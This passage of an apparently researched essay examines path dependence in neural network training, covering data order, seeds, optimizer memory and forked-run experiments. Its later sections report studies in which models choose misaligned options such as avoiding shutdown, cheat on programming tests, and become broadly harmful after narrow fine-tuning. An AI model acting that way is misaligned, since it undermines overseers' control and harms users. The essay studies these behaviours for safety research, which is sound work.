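With one batch from each source, the ratio is 100% because the only possible shuffles are the two blocked orders. It falls to 26% with 10 batches from each source, 8.2% with 100 and about 2.6% with 1,000. A shuffle of 1,000 batches from each source would have to be more than 19 standard deviations from the average to produce even half of the blocked effect.

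A random shuffle can produce the blocked orders, but the odds are like those in the 2022 exchange. With only 27 batches from each source, a shuffle puts every A batch before every B batch about once in 2 × 10^15 attempts. A developer who sorts the data this way supplies 51 bits of selection. If the recipe has separate stages and the software shuffles only within each stage, no seed can swap the stages.

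The calculation assumes that the weights move so little during training that the initial gradients and Hessians remain accurate. This is rarely true over thousands of batches. The calculation also treats batches from one source as identical, but real batches differ, and shuffling them adds further variation.

The 2.6% figure also doesn't account for unstable dynamics that magnify small differences. Kwok and colleagues found such dynamics early in training, and Li and colleagues found that some networks trained on a parentheses task learned different rules when only the data order changed. The figure therefore describes how weakly shuffling imitates a curriculum before any amplification, and it doesn't limit how much two shuffled runs can differ. If shuffled runs end with different goals, order has mattered, but a curriculum could still change the outcome even if they all agree.

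Pretraining may offer little amplification of this kind. *Insignificance of SGD Noise in Online Learning* examines training in which the model keeps receiving new examples instead of repeating a fixed set, including runs on the web-text collection C4. It concludes that the randomness of batches acts only as noise in this setting, with no benefit beyond its effect on training efficiency. This finding concerns performance, so models could still differ in particular behaviours. But it means we should expect similar scores across shuffles, whether or not a deliberate ordering would change the model.

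### Optimizer memory and fading traces

The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* objected to such mathematics because large systems instead use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares.

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows how much optimizer memory changes the effect of batch order. Under momentum, the simplest form of such memory, each step follows a running average of recent gradients, so a batch near the end of training has only partly taken effect when training stops. If the average keeps a fraction β of its previous value at each step, the batch at position *r* out of *K* counts with weight 1 − β^(*K*−*r*+1). For β = 0.9 and 16 batches, the first batch has weight 0.815 and the last has weight 0.1. Reordering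 the batches therefore changes the final parameters by an amount proportional to the step size η, which for small steps is much larger than a change proportional to η².

Sweeney confirmed the difference by replaying different orders from the same saved state. The variance due to order grew as a power of the step size, with an exponent of 4 under plain gradient descent, 2 under momentum, and 1.83 under AdamW.

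Shuffling is a better test of this part of the order effect. When β is 0.9 and the run is long, the typical effect of a shuffle is about 23% of the blocked effect, by the same kind of calculation as before, regardless of the number of batches. But this effect comes almost entirely from the last few dozen batches, because earlier ones have already had nearly their full influence. Changing the seed can change which batches come last, but that is only a small part of what changes when a developer moves a whole stage of training.

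Shuffle noise can still make a close comparison unreliable. Sweeney fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles for each. At the largest step size, the mixtures differed in average loss by 0.0013, while the standard deviation due to data order was 0.0042. Comparisons based on a single shuffle reversed the sign of the difference 43.7% of the time. These differences in loss are tiny and provide little evidence about whether a model has acquired a different goal.

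Later training may also erase the effects of order. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney trained pairs of models on two sources in opposite orders, taking one plain gradient descent step on each source. Using the bracket and both models in a pair, Sweeney identified which model had followed which order in 66 of 72 cases (92%) across four language models. With only one model from the pair, the method did no better than chance on three of the four.

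Sweeney tested how long the trace lasts by giving both models in each of 20 pairs the same further updates on a third source. Eighteen pairs began with a difference in the predicted direction. In those pairs, the median share of the trace remaining was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen.

This is evidence against the view that order leaves lasting marks, at least for small differences of this kind. In the L1 example, however, the boundary survived thousands of steps. The penalty may have left the network in a state that fitted the data and had almost no gradient to move it elsewhere. Hebbar and Hubinger list a similar mechanism as a possible source of high path dependence, in which features learned early remove the gradients that would have built alternatives. A goal that fits all the training data could persist for the same reason, since nothing in the data penalises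 it. Training for sixteen updates on a third source does not test that possibility.

The order effect can also be hard to find in an overall score. In one of the models, Sweeney used the bracket to pick ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that contributed most to the difference in loss between the two orders. Reducing their influence on training shrank that difference by a median of 32%. Doing the same to equally common tokens with bracket scores near zero had almost no effect. A difference concentrated in so few tokens could easily disappear in a benchmark average, so matching scores are weak evidence that two orders produced the same model.

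### When a model shapes its own data

Everything so far concerns data that exist before training begins. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected path dependence to come mainly from models that influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning and active learning, where the model helps choose its examples. This feedback does not normally arise when a language model learns to predict existing text, because its guess about one word does not change the next word in the document. The commenter thought step-by-step reasoning might introduce it if language models learned from reasoning they had written themselves.

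The same feedback makes it hard to trace a trained agent's behaviour back to particular experiences. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that existing methods for this assume a fixed dataset, which online reinforcement learning does not have. Removing an early experience from the record would not show what the agent would have encountered without it.

The Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows how much feedback can amplify a random difference. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but its final value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one urn out of five, a single colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls. By contrast, shuffling a fixed set of red and blue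 balls changes their order but not their shares.

The urn resembles an agent that can earn the same reward by pursuing either of two objects and gets more practice with whichever it happens to choose. The comparison fails when the reward favours one object, because that reward can correct a preference that arose early by chance. The comparison applies best to underspecified tasks like that of the maze agents, although their seeds also gave them different mazes.

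Feedback also makes an intervention's effect depend on its timing. Adding one red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from one half to two thirds. Adding it after 1,000 draws, if the urn is then evenly balanced, raises the expected share by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Agreement across seeds is stronger evidence against path dependence in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, provided that the agents' training could have gone differently. In reinforcement learning, a seed can change what the agent encounters, which alters training more than reshuffling the data does, so the runs cover more of the possible courses of training.

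This advantage shrinks when the agent already has strong tendencies at the start. An urn that begins with 50 red and 50 blue balls follows the same rule, but its final share of red has a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points. An urn that begins with 90 red and 10 blue balls ends near 90% red just as reliably. Someone who repeated either experiment with new random draws would get similar results each time and could miss how much they depended on the starting mixture. Large language models may also have strong tendencies when reinforcement learning begins, because they have already been pretrained. If every run starts from the same pretrained model, changing the reinforcement learning seed doesn't change that starting point.

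## The view that disagreement across seeds need not be path dependence

When two seeds of one recipe produce agents with different goals, the difference between the finished models does not show whether they diverged early or late in training. If several goals fit the training data equally well, randomness in the last few thousand steps could determine which one a model ends up with, whatever happened before.

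Two hypothetical training processes each run for 100,000 steps and produce agents that seek either gems or lines. In the first, chance permanently sets the agent's preference within the first 1,000 steps. In the second, the preference has a 10% chance of switching in every block of 1,000 steps, and the agent keeps whichever one it has when training stops. Both processes produce half gem-seekers and half line-seekers, so a researcher could run a thousand seeds of each and find no difference in their final preferences.

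Under the first process, a developer who inspects the agent halfway through training can see its final preference, and an early correction could last. Under the second, the same inspection predicts the final preference no better than chance. An inspection 10,000 steps before the end would predict it correctly about 55% of the time, and one 1,000 steps before the end would do so 90% of the time. An early correction would wear off at the same rate. The developer would do better to inspect the finished agent and train it a little longer if its preference is wrong.

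Even the second process is path dependent in the broadest sense, because the last steps are also part of training. But it lacks the persistence that early checks and corrections rely on. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* outlines a similar case, in which two mutually exclusive features seem to determine a model's behaviour until a later component destroys them both, along with any safety properties that came with them.

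### Lucky seeds

Some variation between runs does not reflect a lasting difference between models. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The run with the highest score on the first half did no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

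Jordan explains this with a model of independent errors. Each test image *i* has some probability ε*ᵢ* that a fresh run will misclassify it, and errors on different images are uncorrelated across runs. For instance, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, about 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Under this model, the variance of the error rate on *n* test images is

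(1/*n*²) Σ ε*ᵢ*(1 − ε*ᵢ*),

which shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. Subtracting this quantity from the observed variance, with a small correction for *n*, gives an estimate of how much the runs truly differ. For runs of 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.149 points on the test set but only about 0.033 points in true accuracy. The runs still disagreed about particular images, but for someone who cares about average accuracy on similar photographs, one seed was as good as another.

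After only four passes, the true standard deviation across runs was 0.52 points, and runs that did well on one half of the test set also did well on the other. Longer training removed most of these differences in quality, as one would expect if performance has low path dependence.

The same mathematics shows why a difference in goals does not average out over many inputs. Jordan proves that the variance in true error equals the average covariance between a model's errors on two randomly chosen inputs. The result applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether an agent heads for the gem. If half of all agents choose the gem in every maze and the other half never do, the covariance is 0.25 for every pair of mazes, and testing on more mazes does not reduce it. The maze agents' preferences, which were too strong for chance to explain, are lasting differences of this kind.

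The low variation between runs on ordinary photographs does not extend to unfamiliar images. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger collection, and estimated a true standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was 0.257 points, which is 58 times the variance. Accuracy on sketches was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet, another collection unlike the training data (*R*² = 0.001), so the variation did not come from some runs being better models overall.

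Jordan leaves the cause open, but underspecification is a likely one. A single difference in what a network has learned, such as how much it relies on colour, can change its answers to a whole class of unfamiliar inputs. Those errors are correlated, so more testing does not average them out. Such a difference between models is real, but it could have arisen at any point in training.

### Sampling from a fixed distribution

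On one view, runs could differ in this lasting way without the path mattering much. Suppose training amounts to drawing a solution at random from a fixed distribution. Each seed is then a new draw, so outcomes vary, but the probability of each outcome depends on the architecture and data, not on the order in which the network learns things.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, or training on random batches.) Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function *f*. Discarding every function that makes a mistake on the training set *S* leaves the Bayesian posterior

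*P*_B(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*),

where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of the functions that fit. The researchers compared this with *P*_SGD(*f* | *S*), the frequency with which training actually arrives at *f*.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and identified each function by its answers on 100 test images. There are about 10^30 possible sets of answers, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both the training and Bayesian distributions. Their probabilities under the two distributions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers estimated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which makes the agreement more impressive.

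This is good evidence that one can predict how often training finds a given solution without following the path it takes, but much weaker evidence that the influence of a run's starting point fades during training. Mingard and colleagues define *P*_SGD by averaging over random initial weights, and describe it as a measure of the size of a function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that function. Suppose half of all starting points always lead to *f* and the other half to *g*. The starting point then determines the outcome of every run, yet the frequencies of *f* and *g* could still match the Bayesian ones exactly.

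The test also told functions apart only by their answers to 50 or 100 items like those in the training data. Two networks that agree on all of these items could still follow different rules on other inputs.

A theory of how training might sample within a single run would answer the first objection. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats training with a constant step size as a process that moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it. The fluctuations have a stationary distribution, meaning that their long-run statistics do not depend on where the process began. But that distribution is centred on one optimum. If two goals belong to separate basins, a run could stay in the basin it entered, even if its long-run behaviour there does not depend on where it entered. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017)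 derives a broader sampling result, but it assumes that gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training, neither of which ordinary training guarantees.

### How long the starting point matters

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 different sizes, with ten seeds for each size. They averaged the test accuracies for each size and used the gap between the highest and lowest averages to measure how strongly the trained network still depends on the size of its initial weights.

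With plain SGD, a small step size and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every setting fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Extending training from 300 passes to 5,000 barely changed the gap. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points under otherwise similar conditions. A well-tuned standard recipe, with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

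A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let it compute *abx*, and train it on one example with the loss (*abx* − *y*)². If the steps are infinitesimally small, *a*² and *b*² change at the same rate,

d(*a*²)/d*t* = d(*b*²)/d*t* = −4*abx*(*abx* − *y*),

so the difference *D* = *a*² − *b*² keeps its initial value forever. Weight decay of strength λ adds −2λ*a*² to the first rate and −2λ*b*² to the second. The difference then fades as *D*(*t*) = *D*(0)e^(−2λ*t*). What matters is the accumulated decay, so thousands of extra steps achieve little if each one contributes almost none. In the image classifiers, multiplying the decay strength by the sum of the step sizes gives the corresponding measure. When it was about 0.94, a gap of 17.4 points remained, and at about 4.7 the gap was below one point.

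Even in the small model, weight decay does not erase every effect of initialization, because the sum *a* + *b* always keeps its initial sign. This sign does not affect the output, since reversing the signs of both weights leaves *abx* unchanged. In a larger network, an initial difference that persists in this way might affect behaviour on new inputs.

For the same reason, a gap of zero in the image classifiers does not show that their runs retained nothing from the start. Das and colleagues varied one feature of the initial weights and averaged over seeds, which removes any influence of the particular random draw. Jordan found that this influence can be large. Multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training produced a network that disagreed with the unaltered network on 5.14% of test images after 128 passes through the training data, compared with 5.19% for networks trained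 from two entirely different seeds.

### Branching a run

A researcher can find out when an outcome becomes fixed by copying a run partway through training and continuing the copies with different randomness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this a forked-run experiment. The copies must include more than the weights. As Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) point out in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, the optimizer's memory and the run's place in the data order also shape later steps. If the copied state is complete enough, earlier training affects the next update only through that state.

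Let θ*ₜ* be the complete state at step *t*, and let *Y* be 1 if the finished agent seeks gems and 0 if it seeks lines. The variance of *Y* splits as it did for recipes, here into the variance among branches from the same point and the variance between branch points. The share of the outcome already fixed at step *t* is the variance between branch points divided by the total:

*F*(*t*) = Var(E[*Y* | θ*ₜ*]) / (E[Var(*Y* | θ*ₜ*)] + Var(E[*Y* | θ*ₜ*])).

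For the imaginary process that settles early, *F* is 1 from step 1,000 onwards. For the one that keeps switching, *F* is almost zero halfway through training, about 1% when 10,000 steps remain and 64% when 1,000 remain. No mid-training check of the state at step *t* can explain a larger share of the variance in the outcome than *F*, so if *F* is low, better tools for reading networks will not help.

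To estimate *F*, the researcher must subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the branch-point averages. With *k* branches from each point, chance contributes 1/*k* of the variance within branch points. For example, with five branches from every point and outcomes decided by fair coin flips, the averages have a variance of 0.05, a fifth of the total, even though the branch point has no influence.

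*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports a well-known experiment of this type on image classifiers. The researchers trained two copies of a network from the same point with different data orders, then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. They counted the copies as having reached the same region if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line. Copies made at the start of training failed this test in all but the smallest network, and the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later passed, with the region fixed after 1.5% of training in one network, 3% in another, and 16% and 20% in two networks trained on ImageNet. Giving every copy a full-length run made no difference in the two smaller of these networks, so the later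 copies there did not pass just because they had less time to drift apart.

This looks like the process that settles early, although sharing a region is not the same as sharing behaviour. Kwok and colleagues note that connected networks can still differ on individual examples. They also found that a large enough disturbance could separate two copies even halfway through training, so an outcome that ordinary noise no longer changes may still respond to a deliberate intervention. (Fine-tuned language models do not always end in a single region.)

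Predictions seem to become fixed more gradually. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, branched small language models at four points and measured how much the branches' predictions differed, as a fraction *R* of the difference between independent runs. Their measure behaves much like a variance, so 1 − *R* plays the role of *F*. If *b* is the amount of training before the branch and *T* the total, they found

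1 − *R* ≈ 0.857 (*b*/*T*)^0.445.

By this formula, about 8% of the variation is fixed after 0.5% of training, 34% after an eighth and 63% at the halfway point. The formula cannot hold to the end of training, where it gives 86% but the true value must be 100%. Over the range tested, no single moment settled the outcome, and both early training and later noise mattered a good deal.

A learned goal might follow either pattern, and these experiments measured regions of weights and predictions about text, not goals. The maze agents would be well suited to testing this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that a full run takes 40 minutes, so twenty runs, each branched at five points into five continuations, would take fewer than 350 GPU hours. Each continuation would need new mazes and new randomness in the agent's actions. If *F* were already close to 1 after a tenth of training, inspecting the agent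 at that stage could in principle reveal which object it would go on to seek.

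## Does changing the order of training change what is learned more than changing the seed?

To find out whether the order of training stages affects what real models learn, researchers have to change the order and compare the effect with the variation across seeds. Branching a run or repeating it with new seeds can't reveal the effect of order, because every copy goes through the stages in the same order.

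Few experiments change only the order of training. Some do this by training on identical examples in a new order. Others change when a certain kind of data enters training, which usually also changes how much of it the model gets. Still others change the data itself, and a large effect in those experiments is weak evidence about order because different data can produce a different model on its own.

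### The same examples in a new order

Elgaar and Amiri reordered an entire pretraining run. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), they trained language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens each. Every model trained on the same fixed samples of text. One order was random, and the other three sorted the samples from low to high on a linguistic score: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. (At 1 billion weights they compared only the random order and the verb curriculum.)

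They recorded 14 statistics at each checkpoint and used them to divide training into phases. The smallest models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. Van der Wal and colleagues had already found consistent phases across seeds. Neither the order nor the seed matters much on this coarse description, but two models could go through the same phases and still learn different things.

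Some specific abilities responded more strongly to training order. On one kind of grammar question, the verb curriculum beat the random order by 12, 19 and 14 percentage points in the three smallest models. It led by 1 point at 160 million weights and trailed by 1.5 points at 410 million. Training was also less stable under the random order in the smaller models, and this difference narrowed with size.

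Some of the differences may have nothing to do with order. On another grammar test, the word-frequency curriculum was 34 points behind the random order at 70 million weights, 17 points ahead at 160 million and 15 points behind at 410 million. An effect that reverses twice as models grow looks a lot like run-to-run variation. Elgaar and Amiri trained several seeds only at 14 and 31 million weights, so their results can't distinguish an effect of order from run-to-run variation in larger models. Sorting also changed when models saw different kinds of text. The frequency curriculum, for instance, put more computer code early and more web pages late. The order clearly had some effect, since reversing the verb curriculum in a 31-million-weight model removed the curriculum's late advantage in accuracy, but the experiment does not show which feature of the order was responsible.

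Fine-tuning allows a tighter comparison because each run is short enough to repeat. *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) uses several kinds of exercise that the researchers generated from neuroscience papers, including definitions, critiques of methods, and questions that require two pieces of evidence. They fine-tuned a model on two kinds in consecutive blocks, then repeated the run with the blocks swapped, keeping the examples, number of steps and seed the same. In a third run, they shuffled the examples together. They ran all three versions with each of three seeds and tested each model on a kind of exercise that was not in its training data.

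Training order had its clearest effect when models trained on definitions and critiques and were tested on two-evidence questions. Earlier runs had shown that definitions help with these questions and critiques hurt. In a model with 4 billion weights, accuracy was 9.55 points higher when the definitions came last than when they came first, and 7.75 points higher than when the data was shuffled. The gap between definitions last and definitions first was similar in models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, at 8.21 and 9.62 points.

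The confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of the order effect across seeds was about 1.1 points in the 4-billion-weight model, 0.4 points in the smaller one and 3 points in the larger one. These figures could understate the seed's full effect, because each comparison pairs runs with the same seed, so any effect a seed has on both orders equally cancels out. They do show that the advantage of putting definitions last was not due to a single seed.

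Most other pairs of exercises did not behave this way. Siboni and Rostami had recorded a prediction in advance that putting the more helpful exercise last would give a gain of half the difference between the two exercises' measured effects. Of eight pairs tested at 4 billion weights, order had a reliable effect in three, and in two of those it went against the prediction (by 5.5 and 4.1 points). In five of the eight pairs, the data also ruled out the predicted size of the gain. Order can therefore matter a good deal in fine-tuning, but how much each exercise helps is not enough to predict when.

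In the shuffled runs for definitions and critiques, accuracy was 7.75 points below the better order but only 1.8 points above the worse one. In the small-step calculation for two data sources, shuffling leaves the weights about midway between those from the two blocked orders. Accuracy need not change evenly as the weights move, but the mismatch suggests that the calculation may not apply to whole stages of training.

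The effect seems to come from recency. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, usually falls during fine-tuning, so the last block moves the weights less than the first. When the researchers kept the rate constant, the advantage of putting definitions last grew from 9.55 to 15.12 points. This is systematic path dependence, but it offers little reassurance to a developer who hopes to correct a model early, because the most recent training has the most influence.

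### Traces of order

Some effects of order persist through much further training. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. Each name was replaced with a random string so that the model could not draw on its pretraining. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activations, then distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names they had not been trained on.

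Next, the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes over all six sets mixed together. Nothing in the mixed data distinguished early names from late ones, yet new probes were still right about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This trace of training order lasted far longer than those Sweeney measured. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing pushes gradient descent to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the training objective.

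In four runs, each with its own set of invented names, the direction from early to late was nearly the same. Someone who compared only those runs would see agreement and could not tell that the pattern depended on the order of training, which is the situation the hidden-path-dependence argument describes. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. When fine-tuned to report when it had learned a name, the model was right about 80% of the time on names outside that extra training. None of these results involves a change in what the model pursues.

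The course of training can also change how a network stores what it learns without changing what it learns. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that grokked, improving on new examples only after a long delay, with networks that improved steadily. Both kinds learned the same features, but the researchers could compress some of the steadily trained networks to a twenty-fifth of their size, five times the compression they achieved with grokked ones. *Same features, different encodings*, by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, gives an example in which networks that classify snapshots of a simulated magnet learn to calculate its energy whether they grok or improve steadily. Comparing only the features would therefore miss the path's strong effect on how efficiently the networks encode them.

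### When safety data enter pretraining

Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests can add safety data during pretraining as well as in later stages. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to start adding it. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the risks, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In some runs, they also inserted a special tag into harmful passages. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and trained the model only on safe text until then.

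When the models generated text by ordinary sampling, those that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The model that never received safety data was the least safe, although its training text contained nothing harmful. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, starting on safety data at about 20% worked best.

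The ranking changed when the researchers generated answers with SafeBeam, a method that drafts several continuations at once and drops those most likely to produce the harmful-content tag. The safest model was then the one that had received safety data from the start. The researchers suggest that this model had more time to associate the tag with harmful text, while a later start lets a model learn general language and facts before safety training begins.

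A later start also means less safety data. The four models were trained on the mixture that contained it for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, as it should have if the amount explained everything and more were always better. This is reasonable evidence that timing matters, but a cleaner test would give every model the same safety documents and change only when they appeared.

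The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the pretraining seed. Its error bars for ordinary sampling come from five seeds, but these appear to have been used to generate answers, not to repeat the pretraining. The SafeBeam results, which involve no random sampling, have no error bars. If each start time was tested with only one pretraining run, the seed could account for some of the difference between starting at 20% and at 60%.

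### Stories about aligned and misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the content of pretraining to test the hypothesis that language models behave worse because their training text contains so many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI acted as its developers would want in one model's documents but not in the other's.

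The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option would help the AI pursue many different goals, for example by letting it avoid being shut down. On questions that had matching documents, a model without the synthetic stories chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% with aligned stories and rose to 51% with misaligned stories. On questions without matching documents, aligned stories reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, and misaligned stories made no difference.

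Random guessing would give about 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had no firm tendency either way, whereas 9% shows a clear tendency. Much of the difference remained after later training on conversations and on preferences between answers. When a prompt then asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, while the one trained without synthetic stories chose it 34% of the time.

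A larger test gave a less encouraging result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

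On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on stories did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained without stories. When the researchers tested the models as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

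The two experiments therefore agree on the questions they share, and both produced an odd result. In the OpenAI experiment, the model trained on misaligned stories did better on some conversation tests than the model without stories. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after later training, the model with misaligned stories throughout pretraining chose misaligned options less often than the one without synthetic stories. Both teams suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier for later training to correct. It is still unclear why the effect faded outside the multiple-choice questions.

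The amount of data is one possible reason. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of stories in their main runs, sixteen times as many as OpenAI. But they got most of the benefit from adding only 500 million tokens late in training, about one and a half times OpenAI's amount, although the same number of tokens may have less effect on a model that has had more pretraining.

Moving the stories earlier might not have helped much either. Tice and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens of stories either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the very end. This tests timing better than the comparison with safety data, because the documents stay the same. Before any conversational training, the stories had a larger effect when they came later. After conversational training, a model that saw aligned stories throughout pretraining chose misaligned options 13.2% of the time,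 while one that saw less than a tenth as many, all at the very end, did so 15.2% of the time. Timing mattered more for the misaligned stories. Some late insertions caused an increase in misalignment that survived later training, but spreading the stories throughout pretraining did not.

The later training seems a more likely explanation. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. In the OpenAI experiment, scores on almost all the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, whichever documents a model had trained on, and this could make earlier differences matter less. But the two experiments also used different models and tests, and neither varied only the later training.

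Seed noise is another possible explanation, and neither experiment measured it. OpenAI trained one model per condition. Tice and colleagues did the same because each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU hours. Their error bars reflect different wordings of the questions. Seed noise is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, especially as the models with late insertions also improved. It could much more easily explain the small differences in the OpenAI experiment.

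The OpenAI experiment gives no estimate of how much scores vary with the seed, so suppose for illustration that changing the seed alone gives a test score a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3√2 ≈ 4.2 points, so gaps of up to about 8 points would be unremarkable even if there were no real effect. A real effect of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. On a benchmark that tests concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned stories did better than the one trained on aligned stories, and without repeated runs nobody can tell whether this would happen again.

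### Emergent misalignment and the learning-rate schedule

In emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein studied with insecure code, training data affects a model's behaviour far beyond the data's subject. The model can give harmful answers even to a remark like "I am bored". Researchers have produced the same effect with risky financial advice and with bad advice on medicine and car maintenance. One explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to imitate a harmful kind of character that it learned about in pretraining. Another is that fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training.

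The financial data also underspecifies the solution. A model could fit the data by giving bad advice only about money or by becoming harmful in general. If the course of training determines which one a model learns, some way of training on the same data should produce the narrower solution.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, which controls how step size changes during training, could lead a model to a different solution. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others made it rise and fall in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss on the financial data and a better alignment score on other questions. A large gap in alignment within such a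 pair would suggest that the schedule had led to a different solution.

With only 24 test questions, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points. Picking the largest gap from many pairs exaggerates any difference, so even these small figures probably overstate the effect. Among the schedules, a lower loss on the financial data generally went with worse alignment, and how well a model had learned the bad advice mattered more than which schedule it was trained on.

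This is evidence for low path dependence in one kind of fine-tuning. It covers one dataset and one model, and every run started from the same weights and lasted about 300 steps. A schedule changes the speed of training but not the order of the data, so the result does not rule out an effect of order. The content of the data did make a difference when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted ones caused more.

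### Comparing seeds and recipes

Showing that a recipe matters more than a seed requires measuring both effects on the same scale. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scale from the probabilities that language models assign to the same 10,000 texts, and measures the distance between two models in bits per byte of text. Copies of a 410-million-weight model trained with different seeds were about 0.1 apart. Models of different sizes from the same family were 0.15 to 1.7 apart, and fine-tuning typically moved a model by 0.40.

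On this scale, most changes to the training recipe have a larger effect than changing the seed. However, the researchers left out two of the nine seeds because the loss spiked in those runs, which makes the variation between seeds look smaller than it was. The scale doesn't include changes to the order of training.

The distance also does not measure goals. Storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory typically moved the model by 0.44, more than fine-tuning did, yet there is no obvious reason why rounding the weights should change its goals. Conversely, a model could acquire a different goal that affects its behaviour only in rare situations, and its probabilities for ordinary text might hardly change.

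To compare the effects of order and seed directly, an experiment would need to train on the same data in different orders, use several seeds for each order, and test which candidate goal the model learned. None of the language-model experiments here does all three. Siboni and Rostami changed the order and repeated the runs, but they measured accuracy. Tice et al. and OpenAI tested whether models choose misaligned actions, which is closer to a goal, but they trained each version only once.

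Experiments on small networks come closer to answering this question. Li and colleagues varied both training recipes and seeds, but their networks learned rules, not goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested what their agents pursued, but they changed colours and backgrounds instead of the order of training. Brown and Young's experiment, which swapped two training stages, remains the most direct evidence that order can affect something like a goal, at least in small reinforcement learning agents.

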